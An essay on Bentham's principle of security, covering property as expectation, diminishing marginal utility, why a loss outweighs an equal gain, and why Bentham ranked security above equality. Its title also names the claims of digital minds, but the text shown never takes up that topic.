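# Bentham's principle of security, its priority over equality, and the claims of digital minds

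## Background: the four aims of civil law and property as an expectation

Jeremy Bentham's principle of security holds that the law should protect what people have and what they count on having, and that this protection should take priority over spreading wealth more equally when the two conflict. Bentham (1748–1832) was the English jurist who gave modern utilitarianism its systematic form, and he judged every law by the happiness it produces. The principle therefore seems puzzling at first, because it can forbid taking property from one person even when doing so would make another much happier.

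The Ames Foundation's *The Concept of Property and Some Illustrative Cases*, a chapter of teaching materials for American law students, raises the question of whether the legislator may take a small thing that makes its owner only mildly happy and give it to many people whom it would make ecstatic. Bentham's answer starts from his view of law's purpose.

### The greatest happiness principle and the four aims

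In *A Fragment on Government* (1776), Bentham wrote that the greatest happiness of the greatest number is the measure of right and wrong. By happiness he meant pleasure and freedom from pain, and he held that nothing else is good in itself. A community's happiness is the sum of its members' happiness, with each member counting equally. He included every creature that can suffer, not only human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), he later dropped the words "of the greatest number" because he had come to think that they could excuse heavy sacrifices by a minority, and that ignoring the minority's feelings leads to less happiness overall.

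Nobody can work out that sum for every statute, and Bentham did not expect legislators to. He wanted them to have more immediate aims. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he set four for civil law, the branch that distributes rights and obligations among citizens: subsistence, abundance, equality and security.

Subsistence means enough to live on, such as the grain that feeds a farmer's household through the winter. Bentham thought the law could do almost nothing to provide it directly. In the chapters reprinted in C. B. Macpherson's anthology *Property* (1978), he argues that hunger is a stronger motive to work than any statute could supply, and a surer one, because an offender may hope to escape a penalty but nobody can escape the need to eat. Bentham wrote that the legislator would achieve nothing by ordering people to cultivate the land, but would probably do enough by securing to farmers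 the fruits of their labour.

Abundance is the surplus beyond subsistence, such as a second year's grain in the barn. Bentham also saw no need for laws requiring people to get richer, because wants grow as means grow. He even defended luxury, because a rich society has something to fall back on. In a bad year, for example, a brewery or a starch factory can switch to making food.

Bentham used "equality" to mean an even distribution of property, not equal political or civil rights. If a legislator has ten plots of unowned land to hand out and ten families in the same circumstances, he should give each family a plot, since he has no reason to favour one over another.

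Security is the widest of the four aims. It covers a person's body, reputation, possessions and "condition", meaning his standing in life, for instance as a husband or a parent. Laws against stealing a farmer's crop and against slandering him both serve security.

Bentham singled security out because of its relation to time. Subsistence and equality can be assessed at a single moment, but security always concerns the future. A tenant who is secure in his farm can expect to still have it next year. From this Bentham concluded that security is the principal object of the law. This does not follow by itself, because an aim can concern the future without outweighing the others. His case rests mainly on the harms that follow when the state takes people's property. He also ranked the aims less rigidly than his conclusion suggests. He ranked subsistence equally with security, calling the two "life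 itself" and the other aims, abundance and equality, its ornaments. He admitted that the boundaries between the four aims are blurred and that choosing among them sometimes takes a complex calculation.

### Why liberty is not a fifth aim

Bentham expected his readers to be surprised that liberty is missing from the list. He counted it as part of security. Personal liberty is security against one kind of injury to the person, such as a neighbour locking a man in a cellar. Political liberty is security against injustice from members of the government, such as a minister locking him up without charge.

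Bentham argued that one person's right always consists of obligations on others. My right to a field is everyone else's duty to leave its produce alone. Each obligation removes some liberty, meaning the ability to do as one likes. Some of his contemporaries avoided this result by defining liberty as the power to do whatever does not hurt another, which Bentham thought was an abuse of the word. He replied that the liberty to do evil is still liberty, and that under their definition a man could not tell whether he was free to act until he had traced every consequence of the act. So the law cannot protect anything, including liberty, without restricting liberty somewhere. It can forbid particular interferences, and being safe from those is a form of security.

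For Bentham, every property right burdens all non-owners, so whoever proposes one must show that its benefit exceeds the burden. An owner also cannot appeal to liberty as a separate and higher claim when the legislator seeks to take his land, because Bentham holds that liberty is one branch of security and must yield to security in general.

### What it is to own something

For Bentham, to own a thing is to have a settled belief that one will be able to draw certain advantages from it. In Richard Hildreth's translation, "Property is nothing but a basis of expectation". Ownership can't be seen or touched, and no combination of physical facts, such as holding a thing, using it, making it or selling it, amounts to owning it. A man in London may own a piece of cloth in the Indies but not the coat he is wearing. Even the food he has eaten may belong to someone else, to whom he must account for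 it.

Bentham argued that such a belief comes from law. A man who is weaker than his neighbours can fence a field, sow it and wait for the harvest only if he can rely on the law's protection. Bentham contrasted him with a hunter who lives without laws and has killed a deer. The hunter can hope to keep it only as long as nobody finds his cave, he stays on watch and he is stronger than his rivals. Bentham called that hope an almost invisible thread, which becomes a cable in society.

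The Ames Foundation's *Outline*, a set of lecture notes, observes that Bentham first makes all expectation of property depend on law and then grants that a natural, though precarious, expectation exists. His broad use of the word "law" partly resolves this difficulty, since it covers even the least agreement among hunters to respect one another's kills. Elsewhere he conceded that "a feeble kind of property" existed before there were laws and that the first legislators took their direction from it. His claim is defensible if it means that law makes expectations strong and lasting enough to build on, but not if it means that law creates them from nothing, which is false.

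One case in the same chapter shows how literally Bentham took his definition. A man who finds a diamond in the earth thinks at once that it is his. Because he can easily hide it, a law awarding it to somebody else will not stop him from hoping to keep it. The law can only disappoint that hope afterwards, which is a reason to let him keep the diamond unless there is a stronger reason not to. Nobody can secretly appropriate a wrecked ship, a mine or an island, so a law announced beforehand can prevent the finder from ever thinking of it as his. The legislator may then refuse it to him without disappointing him. Bentham still leaned towards the finder in these cases, but on the separate ground that the prize rewards industry and adds to the general wealth.

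John Locke also used the example of a hunter and a deer in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the best-known English defence of property. He argued that the deer belongs to the man who killed it, because he owns his labour and has spent it on the animal. For Locke, a law of nature creates this right before any legislature exists, and governments later protect it. Bentham dismissed natural rights of this kind as "nonsense on stilts". His hunter can hope to keep the deer and may be strong enough to defend it, but he has no right to it. Legal protection of his possession is justified only if it makes people happier than they would be without it. In *The Natural and Artificial Right of Property Contrasted* (1832), the radical journalist Thomas Hodgskin sided with Locke against Bentham and set out to prove that people do not owe their sense of security to legislation. Bentham could have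 accepted much of Hodgskin's psychology, given what he says about feeble property, and still denied that a right follows from it. Macpherson, who criticises Bentham from another direction, suggests that defenders of property needed a new argument because Rousseau had shown that the natural-rights argument could be used against unequal property. He thinks the new argument is full of fallacies.

An owner who accepts Bentham's account of property instead of Locke's loses some protection, since a legislature that made his right can unmake it. The same problem arises in American law. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and the Ames Foundation's chapter raises the question of what the courts should say property is, if it is only what they say it is. Bentham held that the legislator owes "the greatest respect" to an expectation he has himself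 produced, because disturbing it causes a proportionate amount of harm. But this restraint depends on consequences, so a large enough gain to others could in principle override it.

### The chain between present and future

Bentham thought the harm was large because people feel pleasure and pain in advance. A farmer takes some pleasure today in next year's harvest, and suffers today from the fear of losing it. Bentham believed that animals live only in the present. A creature that looks ahead needs protection from future losses as well as present ones, as far ahead as it can imagine. Bentham called expectation "a chain which unites our present and our future existence", without which the moments of a life would be separate points. He thought it also extends beyond a person's own death to the generations that follow.

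Expectation makes planning possible. Suppose a man plants an orchard that will bear fruit in ten years. He gives up wages to plant it, borrows money against it and apprentices his son to a cider-maker. Each step makes sense only if he will still have the orchard when the fruit comes. The law secures his reward by stopping other people from taking the fruit, not by paying him for the work. If the state takes the orchard in the ninth year, he loses the trees and the point of nearly everything he did for their sake. Bentham therefore described a person's possessions as the support of his plan of life. He called the hurt of losing what one had counted on the "pain of disappointed expectation", and treated it as an evil distinct from merely being without the thing. He complained that earlier jurists scarcely had the word "expectation" in their vocabulary.

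People have expectations of this kind about more than property. The lecture notes point out that they also expect not to be assaulted, and expect Jones to pay back the five dollars he promised. This fits Bentham's view, since he treated property as one of several branches of security. But his argument protects things only to the extent that someone counts on them. He therefore advised legislators who want a law that runs against present expectations to have it take effect at a distant date, if possible, so that the living will notice no change and the young will grow up prepared for it.

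### The texts

It is hard to say how much of this wording is Bentham's own. He left the work in manuscript, and Étienne Dumont, a Genevan exile, arranged the papers and published them in French in 1802 as *Traités de législation civile et pénale*. Hildreth, an American, translated the parts on civil and penal law into English as *The Theory of Legislation* (1840). Hart, in *Bentham*, thought this a strange project, since it meant translating a "very free version" of an English original back into English. Bentham's executor, John Bowring, published a rival English text in the eleven-volume *Works of Jeremy Bentham* (1838–1843). He edited the *Civil Code* from both Dumont's French and Bentham's original manuscripts. Dumont wrote the introduction to it, so a quotation from those pages is not a quotation from Bentham.

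Bentham's *Pannomial Fragments*, in Bowring's third volume, are sketches for an introduction to a complete code of laws, or "pannomion". He wrote them at various times and never finished them. The latest sheets date from June 1831, a year before his death. Dumont had worked from early drafts, so a passage in the *Civil Code* may be decades older than one in the *Fragments*. Some ideas, including a rule for settling disputes according to who would be most disappointed, date from Bentham's last years.

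The two English versions of the *Civil Code* differ in a sentence explaining why the law should not give one person more than another. In Bowring's, one person's advantage requires "an equivalent disadvantage" for somebody else, which suggests that favouritism transfers happiness without changing the total. In Hildreth's, the advantages on one side "never can be an equivalent" for the disadvantages on the other, so favouritism reduces total happiness. A utilitarian deciding whether to take from one person and give to another needs to know which Bentham believed. A single sentence that has passed through French cannot settle this. The better evidence is the reasoning he gave, in both versions, for thinking that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases.

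## How wealth becomes happiness, and why a loss outweighs an equal gain

Bentham arranged that reasoning as a list of short propositions, which he called axioms of mental pathology. Doctors study pathology to learn what makes bodies suffer, and Bentham wanted a similar record for minds, so that a legislator could look up which pleasures and pains usually follow an event such as losing a purse or inheriting a field. He defined these axioms as propositions about consequences "found by experience", so they are not self-evident truths like those of geometry, and observation can count against them.

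Bentham set out his axioms about wealth twice, in the sixth chapter of the *Civil Code* and again in the *Pannomial Fragments*. Both times he began with wealth a person already holds, then covered gains, losses, and finally transfers from one person to another. He headed the *Civil Code* chapter "Propositions of Pathology on which the advantage of Equality is founded", and the axioms about holding and gaining wealth do favour equality, but his case for leaving owners alone starts with what he added about loss.

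### Wealth held and wealth gained

The historian of economics Guidi, in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, quotes the *Civil Code*'s main propositions about wealth that people already hold. Each portion of wealth brings a portion of happiness. The richer of two people is happier, but the difference in their happiness is smaller than the difference in their wealth. The closer their fortunes are to equal, the greater their total happiness. Sigot, in *Richesse et bonheur dans l’utilitarisme classique de Jeremy Bentham*, reads the propositions about individuals as describing a curve of happiness against wealth that keeps rising but flattens. Economists now call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra pound adds less happiness than the one before.

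Bentham defended both features of the curve. He suggested that anyone who doubted that it keeps rising should give their surplus to the first person who asked for it. To show that it flattens, he imagined a prince as rich as a thousand labourers put together, each of whom has enough to live on and a little to spare. The prince is probably happier than the average labourer, but not a thousand times happier. Bentham thought even five or ten times would be a lot.

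Bentham explained this partly by habit. A man born rich hardly notices his wealth, while a man who has made his own fortune remembers going without. Bentham thought that acquiring things gives keener pleasure than possessing them. Sigot points out that a poor man whose fortune is growing may therefore be as happy as a rich man whose fortune is not. So we cannot use the curve to work out someone's happiness from his income alone. The curve compares people whose wealth has never changed, which is how Bentham framed this first case.

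In the *Fragments*, Bentham gave figures for the curve. He took £10 a year as the minimum income and £1 a year as the unit of wealth, and supposed that wealth could at most double a person's happiness. He wrote that these figures could be used to draw up a table showing the happiness added by each pound between £10 and £10,000, but he did not include the table there. He doubted that even ten thousand times the wealth would generally bring twice the happiness, so he seems to have meant the doubling as a generous limit.

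Many curves fit these figures. A simple one, used here as an illustration and not as Bentham's own formula, is

h(w) = 1 + log₁₀(w/10)/3

where w is yearly income in pounds and h is happiness. It gives 1 at £10, 1.33 at £100, 1.67 at £1,000 and 2 at £10,000. Each tenfold rise in income adds the same third of a unit.

A pound of new wealth does more good if it goes to the poorer person. Bentham claimed that a legislator with £10,000 to distribute would produce 5,000 times as much happiness by giving £1 to each of 10,000 people as by giving everything to one. Sharing also produces more happiness on the illustrative curve, but by a much smaller factor. If everyone starts on £10, an extra pound adds 0.0138 to each person's happiness, or 138 units among 10,000 people, while one person who receives the whole sum gains about 1 unit. Sharing the money therefore produces about 138 times as much happiness,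 which is enough for Bentham's argument for equality. For the factor to be 5,000, the first extra pound would have to supply half of all the happiness that a rise to £10,000 could bring. Bentham seems to have divided his 10,000 recipients by the limit of 2, which treats each pound as the source of its recipient's entire happiness.

### Wealth lost

The first axioms about loss apply the same curve in reverse. The richer someone is, the less happiness they lose when a pound is taken from them. Bentham thought that a rich enough person could lose a small enough sum without feeling it. If the state must raise a fixed amount from people of equal wealth, it does less harm by spreading the charge over more of them. When people's wealth is unequal, charging them in proportion to what they have reduces the harm further.

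In the *Civil Code* Bentham applied this to insurance, which divides a loss among so many subscribers that each hardly feels his share. He praised Frederick the Great of Prussia for a similar policy, under which the state compensated subjects harmed by war or public disasters. He also compared three ways of dividing a common charge. Charging people in proportion to their wealth leaves their relative positions unchanged, while charging the rich a higher proportion brings people closer to equality. Charging everyone the same sum serves neither equality nor security.

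None of this yet makes a loss worse than an equal gain is good. Bentham introduces that difference when he asks his readers to suppose that the loss is unexpected, as he thought losses almost always are, because people naturally hope to keep what they have. He then says that taking a quarter of a man's fortune takes a quarter of his happiness. This cannot be the effect of simply having less, because happiness would then rise in proportion to wealth, which Bentham denied. On the illustrative curve, a man who goes from £1,000 to £750 loses 0.042 of his 1.67 units of happiness, or about 2.5 per cent, which is a tenth of Bentham's figure.

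Bentham may have been giving a rough rule, years before he assigned numbers to the scale. But one would expect the gap if he was counting the experience of being deprived as well as the smaller income that follows. He also acknowledged that the rule breaks down when a loss cuts into physical needs. Losing three-quarters of a fortune can then be ten times as bad as losing half, and "one knows not where to stop".

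### Wealth moved from one person to another

Suppose two people of equal fortune go to court over a sum of money. Bentham says happiness will be greatest if the judge favours the defendant, who has the money, over the plaintiff, who wants it. He gives three reasons.

One reason a loss outweighs an equal gain is that each extra pound adds less happiness as wealth grows. The sum is a larger share of the loser's reduced fortune than of the winner's increased one. If £100 passes between two people who each have £1,000, the loser's happiness falls by 0.0153 and the winner's rises by 0.0138, which is a small difference. By the same arithmetic, two people of equal fortune who toss a coin for £100 can each expect to end up slightly less happy.

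Bentham's next reason is the pain of disappointment. A defendant who loses his case loses something he was counting on, while a plaintiff who loses is left where he was before. Bentham argued that failing to gain cannot hurt as much as losing, because there is no end to the things people fail to gain, and they would otherwise be infinitely miserable. This argument is good for the countless things nobody expects to get, but weaker for a plaintiff who was sure of winning, since he was counting on something too.

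Sigot points out that Bentham's *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* divides the pain of going without into disappointment, which comes when a nearly certain expectation suddenly fails, and regret, which comes from dwelling on a pleasure one once had or might have had. Sigot suggests that someone who loses a thing and someone who fails to get it may feel the same regret, but that the person who loses it is more disappointed because he was surer of having it. If so, possession matters because people usually expect to keep what they have, and the presumption in the defendant's favour should weaken when he had reason to doubt that he would keep the thing.

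Bentham also held that people generally feel grief more strongly than pleasure when the causes are equal. For example, he thought that losing a quarter of a fortune takes away more happiness than doubling it would probably add.

The illustrative curve gives the opposite result. At any income, losing a quarter lowers happiness by 0.0416 and doubling raises it by 0.1003. Bentham's claim holds only if losses weigh at least 2.4 times as much as the curve alone makes them. A more sharply bent curve could produce his result without any extra weight. For example, h(w) = 2 − (10/w)² also starts at 1 and comes very close to 2 at £10,000, and on it the loss of a quarter slightly outweighs a doubling. But that curve has already reached 1.99 at £100, so the next £9,900 adds only about 0.01, and most losses would barely affect a rich man's happiness.

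No such curve can account for one of Bentham's examples in the *Fragments*. He imagines taking £1 a year from a person with £100,000 and giving it to a person with £99,999, and says that the richer person loses more happiness than the other gains. He offers this as one reason gambling does more harm than good. But the transfer only swaps the two people's incomes, so if happiness depended on income alone, the total would stay the same.

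Bentham may have overlooked this. Otherwise, he must have been counting a pain that comes from losing the pound and not from living on £99,999. That pain is most likely disappointment, since Guidi notes that Bentham dropped the general claim about grief and pleasure from the *Fragments*. Dropping it did little to weaken his argument. If a loss hurts more because the owner expected to keep the thing, adding a separate allowance for grief risks counting the same pain twice.

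Bentham never measured how much disappointment adds to a loss, and his remarks on lotteries suggest that the amount varies. Sigot reports that Bentham thought a ticket-holder's hope gives months of pleasure, while his regret at losing is over in a moment. The stake is small and the buyer knows he will probably lose it, whereas a man whose farm the state takes had planned his life around keeping it. A fixed weight of 2.4 is therefore only a convenient way to see what Bentham's claim would imply.

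Giving losses extra weight protects the rich less than one might expect. On the illustrative curve, the happiness that a small sum brings is inversely proportional to income. If losses count 2.4 times as much as gains, a small transfer raises total happiness whenever the loser's income is more than 2.4 times the gainer's. Moving £1 from an income of £1,000 to one of £500 would therefore lower total happiness, but moving it from £10,000 to £10 would raise it. In the second case, the gainer's happiness rises by about 950 times as much as the loser's falls on the curve alone, and by about 400 times as much once the loss is weighted. Bentham reached the same conclusion in his own example, in which moving £1 from an income of £100,000 to one of £10 is a clear gain.

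So the pain of disappointment is a reason against taking someone's property mainly when the person who would gain is about as well off as the owner. Bentham wrote that if only the direct effects on losers and gainers counted, the founders of a new constitution would have sufficient reason to take from the richest until all fortunes were equal or nearly so. He rejected such levelling because he thought it would cause alarm and the collapse of industry.

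### The assumption that everyone feels alike

All these comparisons use one curve for everybody. In the *Civil Code*, Bentham acknowledged that people differ in character, a difference he called "inscrutable", and that no two people are in the same circumstances. He set both facts aside because otherwise he could not have stated any general proposition about wealth and happiness. He conceded that each axiom might be false or inexact in every particular case. He thought it was enough for the axioms to come nearer to the truth than any others and cause the legislator less inconvenience.

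Guidi finds the same assumption in an essay on political representation that Bentham wrote in French in 1789. Bentham's stated argument was that nobody can determine how much happiness different people are capable of, so we must begin by supposing that the amount is the same for all. Guidi thinks Bentham also believed that differences in what people are sensitive to roughly balance out, so that one person's greater pleasure in music offsets another's greater pleasure in food. This is a reasonable guess about tastes, but it does not rule out someone who feels everything more strongly.

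Any axiom that sets one person's gain against another's loss depends on the assumption, though axioms about one person, such as the claim that his hundredth pound adds less than his tenth, do not. Guidi says that Bentham's case for an equal distribution relies entirely on the assumption. Suppose two people share £1,200 and one of them gets twice as much happiness as the other from any given income. On the illustrative curve, their total happiness is greatest when the more sensitive one has £800 and the other £400. Bentham could not have objected to that in principle, because he wrote in the 1789 essay that an impartial observer would value happiness in proportion to its size, whoever enjoyed it.

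Now suppose the legislator knows that one of them is twice as sensitive as the other, but not which one. His best choice is £600 each, because giving the larger share to the wrong person does more harm than giving it to the right one does good. Equal division can therefore be the right policy even if people differ in sensitivity, as long as nobody can tell who is more sensitive.

Some of Bentham's conclusions depend on the assumption far more than others. When £100 passes between two people who each have £1,000, the flattening of the curve favours the present holder so slightly that a gainer about a tenth more sensitive would reverse the result. If losses weigh 2.4 times as much, the gainer would have to be about 2.7 times as sensitive. When a pound moves from an income of £10,000 to one of £10, leaving it with the rich man would be better only if he were hundreds of times as sensitive as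 the poor man. Ordinary differences between people could easily upset the defendant's claim in a lawsuit between equals, but only a being known to feel vastly more than other people could upset the poor man's claim.

Some later utilitarians did not accept that such differences are unknowable. Guidi describes how the economist Francis Edgeworth used the same premise, that pleasure can be measured, to argue for unequal distribution.

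A prior question is whether one person's happiness can be added to another's. Bentham wished for a "moral thermometer" that would register every degree of happiness and suffering, though he admitted that nobody would ever have a perfect one. Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham: Ogre or Prophet?*, notes that Bentham compared adding different people's happiness to adding apples to pears, and called the practice a "fictitious postulatum". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the twentieth century how to measure how much a person wants something by the risk he will take to get it. But the unit on each person's scale is arbitrary. Binmore likens comparing two people's readings to comparing the temperatures of two rooms without knowing whether both thermometers use the same degrees.

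The economist John Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons all the time. Someone with an opera ticket he can't use will ask which of two friends would enjoy it more. Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who does this for a whole society, multiplying each person's scale by a weight to make the scales comparable and then adding up the results. The observer still has to choose the weights. Bentham's assumption amounts to giving everyone the same weight. He defended it only as the nearest available approximation to the truth, so good evidence that one person gains more than another from the same pound would be a reason for him to change the weights.

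## Why equality gives way to security

Bentham rejected levelling wealth, despite its direct gains in happiness, because taking property from some people also harms others who have lost nothing. They become afraid for what they own and may stop working for more.

### The four evils of an attack on property

In the *Civil Code*, Bentham divided the harm into four evils. He called the simplest one non-possession, or not having the thing. A person can suffer it without noticing. If a slanderer talks my friend out of giving me a present I never expected, I feel nothing, but I am still worse off without the present.

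The pain of loss is what an owner feels because the thing he lost was his. It comes from attachment as well as disappointment. A man may be attached to a field because his grandfather cleared it, or because he gave up years of small pleasures to buy it.

When people fear loss, they worry about both what they still have and what they hope to acquire. A merchant who is frightened enough will bury his silver or send it abroad, and eat well only behind closed shutters. He is as rich as before but gets little pleasure from his wealth.

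Industry can be destroyed in two ways, which Bentham describes as losing the power to work and losing the will to work. A weaver who loses his loom may be willing to work but have no tools, and nothing to live on while he finds some. If he expects to lose his next loom as well, he may not bother to replace the one he lost.

Bentham held that non-possession and the pain of loss affect only the victim, while the fear of loss and the destruction of industry spread through society. If a weaver's loom is taken, neighbours who hear about it hesitate to buy another. The damage also spreads through trade, because the spinner who sold the weaver his yarn loses a customer. Bentham noted that plunderers usually start with the rich, but that many poorer people live on what the rich spend.

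When one person takes another's property, the harm of not having it largely cancels out, because the taker gains what the loser lacks. The Irish landowner William Thompson, in *An Inquiry into the Principles of the Distribution of Wealth* (1824), observed that a bushel of corn feeds the man who seizes it as well as the man who grew it. Thompson, a disciple of Bentham, therefore looked for the harm in what the two men feel and what they do afterwards. He supposed that the taker enjoys the corn ten times as much as the grower, and that the grower gives up farming after twelve seizures. The grower still loses more than the taker gains, because he loses a lifetime of harvests.

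Invented figures show how much the result depends on the grower giving up. If each seizure takes a day's food, the taker gains as much as the grower would have got from 120 days' food, while the grower loses about 11,000 days' food over thirty years. For the gain to exceed the loss, the taker would have to enjoy the corn more than 900 times as much as the grower. Even that would not be enough if the neighbours stopped working too, as Thompson thought they would.

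### How alarm reverses the case for levelling

In the *Pannomial Fragments*, Bentham sorted these harms into three orders. First-order effects fall on those who lose or gain from a taking. The second-order evils are the alarm it causes among owners who have lost nothing and the real danger that they will be next. The third-order evil is the collapse of the motive to work.

Bentham thought the second and third orders reversed the first-order case for levelling. Under a policy of complete levelling, the danger of loss becomes a certainty. Anyone who earns more than his share knows he will lose the excess, so he has no reason to earn it. Bentham predicted that such a policy would destroy happiness and then life, since people who do not work would starve.

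Alarm can outweigh a large gain because so many people may feel it. Suppose the state takes £1 a year from each of 1,000 people with £10,000 and gives £1 to each of 1,000 people with £10. On the illustrative curve, the recipients gain 13.8 units of happiness between them. The others lose about 0.03 units between them, even with losses weighted 2.4 times as heavily as gains. In a country of ten million people, alarm would cancel the benefit if it reduced each person's happiness by 1.4 millionths of a unit. For a man on £20 a year, losing less than a fifth of a farthing of income would have the same effect.

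So even slight alarm can decide the matter if nearly everybody feels it. But it is far from obvious that a small tax on 1,000 rich people would frighten ten million others, and some of them might find it reassuring.

Bentham's evidence that alarm spreads is mixed. He blamed Ottoman misrule for the decline of Greece, Egypt and Asia Minor since Roman times, and credited security with the prosperity of the North American colonies. Comparisons on this scale prove little, because the countries differed in many other ways. The colonists had also gained much of their land at the expense of the people already living there.

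Bentham's financial examples are better. He wrote that interest rates rose when Rome cancelled debts, because lenders charge for the risk of not being repaid. The French crown broke its promises so often that its creditors insisted on collecting the taxes themselves. Creditors in England, where the state had kept its word since the revolution of 1688, asked for no such arrangement. In Rome and France, lenders who had reason to expect another default protected themselves, at a cost to everyone else.

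Bentham also thought that industry could recover from great disasters. He compared a nation after a war to an oak that puts out new branches after a storm. He thought only a lasting cause, such as a tyrannical government, could stop people from working altogether. So a taking of property should do much less harm if owners believe that nobody will repeat it. Bentham doubted that they would believe this for long. He compared peoples and governments to tame lions, which become savage again once they taste blood.

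Bentham therefore claimed that the state cannot shake the security of one class without shaking everyone's. His example was a law cutting the interest on loans by a fifth, which he thought harmed lenders as much as if robbers took a fifth of their fortune every year. A landlord who has lent nothing can still see that the same reasoning would justify cutting his rents, on the pretext that landlords are idle and farmers productive. This explains why alarm spreads from lenders to landlords, but it also suggests that a taking should mainly alarm people to whom the reason given for it might also apply.

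### Why equality would not last

Bentham also argued that security should come first because the other aims depend on it. A farmer will not sow unless he expects to reap, so without security there is neither subsistence nor abundance. Bentham added that equality could not last a day without security, since an equal share is worth little if a neighbour can take it. This shows that a society needs some security, but not that a society with plenty of it should always prefer a little more security to a little more equality.

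He also argued that equality requires constant force. Suppose ten families start with equal plots. Within a year, one has a new baby, another has lost its grandfather, and a third has sold its grain for a better plough. Bentham wrote that the state would have to divide everything again after every birth and death, and whenever someone became too ill to live on his share. In the *Civil Code*, he said this would take an army of incorruptible inquisitors to replace what spendthrifts had wasted and seize what careful people had saved.

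Under such a system, Bentham wrote, "prodigality would be wisdom, and none but the mad would be industrious". If 1,000 people divide everything equally, someone whose extra work produces £1 keeps about a farthing of it, and someone who wastes £1 loses only about a farthing. He compared the contest between waste and redistribution to a race between a racehorse and a tortoise.

Levelling would destroy wealth even if everyone kept working, because many valuable things cannot be divided. Bentham estimated that equal division would give each person in England at most £20 a year, which corresponds to property worth £600. Nobody could then own a factory, a laboratory or a large library. Most people who received a piece of a farm with one pond and one barn would get neither. Some labourers would also lose, since Bentham put the earnings of coal-heavers and others doing very hard work at £50 to £200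 a year.

This argument assumes that each thing has a single owner, but a thousand people with £600 each could own a factory together. Bentham objected that common ownership replaces the hope of reward with the fear of punishment. He thought religious communities sustained it only while their members' fervour lasted, and he asked who would choose the dirtiest jobs if they brought no extra reward. But a group can own a factory in common and still pay its members according to their work, so this objection applies more to equal pay than to joint ownership.

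Finally, Bentham thought the poor needed the rich as a reserve, because a country of small, equal fortunes would have nothing to spare in a famine or a war. He called the rich "bankers to the poor". The *Fragments* recommend a scale of wealth with a very rich top and many small steps below it. Bentham wrote that famine would be easier to ward off for a time in England, or even in Ireland, than in British India. But about a million people died in the Irish famine that began in 1845, which suggests that private fortunes are an unreliable reserve. A public store of grain could serve the same purpose.

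### Stopping halfway

Most of these objections apply only to complete equality. In the appendix to the *Civil Code*, Bentham imagined an opponent who points this out. The opponent says that reformers want to trim excessive fortunes and relieve extreme misery, and that it is unfair to judge their proposal by taking it to an absurd extreme.

Bentham answered that forced equalisation "admits not of any moderate or prudent application". If a man may take property from another because the other is richer, a third man who is poorer than both may take from them tomorrow. The same reason applies as long as anyone has a penny more than the beggar at his door. Stopping early would also satisfy nobody. A rich man who had kept his fortune would wonder whether he was next, and a beggar who had received nothing would now envy his neighbours as well as the rich. Each division would set a precedent for another,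 and only caprice or corruption could determine where to stop.

Bentham knew that people often use this kind of argument against good measures, and he said that it suits the foolish and the cowardly better than the wise and the brave. But he thought his version was different, because he was claiming that the levellers could not stop without abandoning their own principle, rather than predicting that they would find it hard to stop.

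That is a good reply to someone who believes that everyone has a right to equal property, as Bentham took his French opponents to believe. It fails if equality is valued because it increases happiness, which was Bentham's own reason for valuing it. A legislator who aims to increase happiness should stop when the next transfer would do more harm than good, so Bentham's theory supplies the stopping point that he said nobody could find. On the illustrative curve, if losses count 2.4 times as much as gains, that point comes when the richer person has 2.4 times as much as the poorer one. Taking account of alarm would make the legislator stop sooner.

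Bentham made the same mistake about the law on interest. He asked why a legislator who takes a fifth of the lenders' income should not take another fifth, and then another. One reason not to is that each cut hurts the lenders more than the last. For a lender with £1,000 a year, the illustrative curve gives a loss of 0.032 for the first £200 and 0.042 for the next. Borrowers also benefit less from each further cut as they become better off.

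In practice, owners must also believe that the legislature will keep to its limit. Evidently they can come to believe this, since many countries have taxed the rich at higher rates for a century without going on to equalise fortunes, and people there have kept working and saving.

### Large losses and small gains

Bentham needed a different argument for compensating the holders of useless public posts, because abolishing such a post has an obvious stopping point. He agreed that the state should abolish these posts, but not that it should ruin the people who hold them. The saved salary only moves from the office-holder, who feels the whole loss, to the taxpayers, who each gain too little to notice. Bentham called the result "An injury felt, and a benefit not felt". Even a father who robs one son to enrich the others does better, because the other sons notice their gain. He thought that abolishing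 100,000 posts without compensation would be no better than abolishing one, since it would ruin 100,000 people and still make hardly anyone noticeably richer.

The illustrative curve does not support Bentham. Suppose a man with £210 a year loses a salary of £200, and ten million taxpayers with £20 a year share the saving. Each gets about a fiftieth of a farthing. The office-holder loses 0.44 units of happiness, or 1.06 if losses count 2.4 times as much as gains, while the taxpayers' gains add up to 1.45. Bentham's argument works only if a gain too small to feel counts for nothing. Even on that assumption, the number of posts abolished matters. If the state abolishes 100,000, each taxpayer gets £2 a year, a tenth of his income, and will certainly notice it.

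The assumption that nobody feels the loss of a penny helps the poor as much as it helps office-holders. If it holds, the state can take a penny from each of a million comfortable people without their feeling it, and use the money to support more than 400 destitute people for a year on Bentham's minimum income of £10.

Thompson denied that spreading a loss makes it disappear. He compared taking 1,000 shillings from one rich man with taking one shilling from each of 1,000 poor people. Even if each poor person suffers only a tenth as much as the rich man, together they suffer a hundred times as much. Small gains add up in the same way, so Bentham's argument does not show that the taxpayers gain less than the office-holder loses. Bentham's claim that compensation would avoid most of the harm is stronger.

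Bentham's opponents said that private interests should give way to the public interest. Bentham replied that the public consists only of individuals, and that if it is right to sacrifice one person's fortune to increase other people's, it is right to sacrifice a thousand. This argument too assumes that each sacrifice brings the same benefit as the last. He also thought it absurd to torment living people for the sake of people who may never be born.

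### Is the priority absolute?

Bentham wrote that when security and equality conflict, "there should be no hesitation: equality should give way". Taken literally, this means that no increase in equality could justify even the smallest loss of security. But Bentham also admitted that each aim in turn has a claim to first place and that choosing can take "a complex calculation", which an absolute ranking would make unnecessary.

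The priority of owners' security also has limits. Kaswan (2008), in *Happiness, Well-Being, and William Thompson’s Social(ist) Utilitarianism*, quotes a passage in which Bentham ranks a destitute person's claim above a rich person's claim to his surplus, because death is worse than disappointment. The passage places subsistence, rather than equality for its own sake, above property.

Bentham's reasons for ranking security above equality all concern consequences, so the ranking is best understood as a rule based on the usual result of weighing those consequences.

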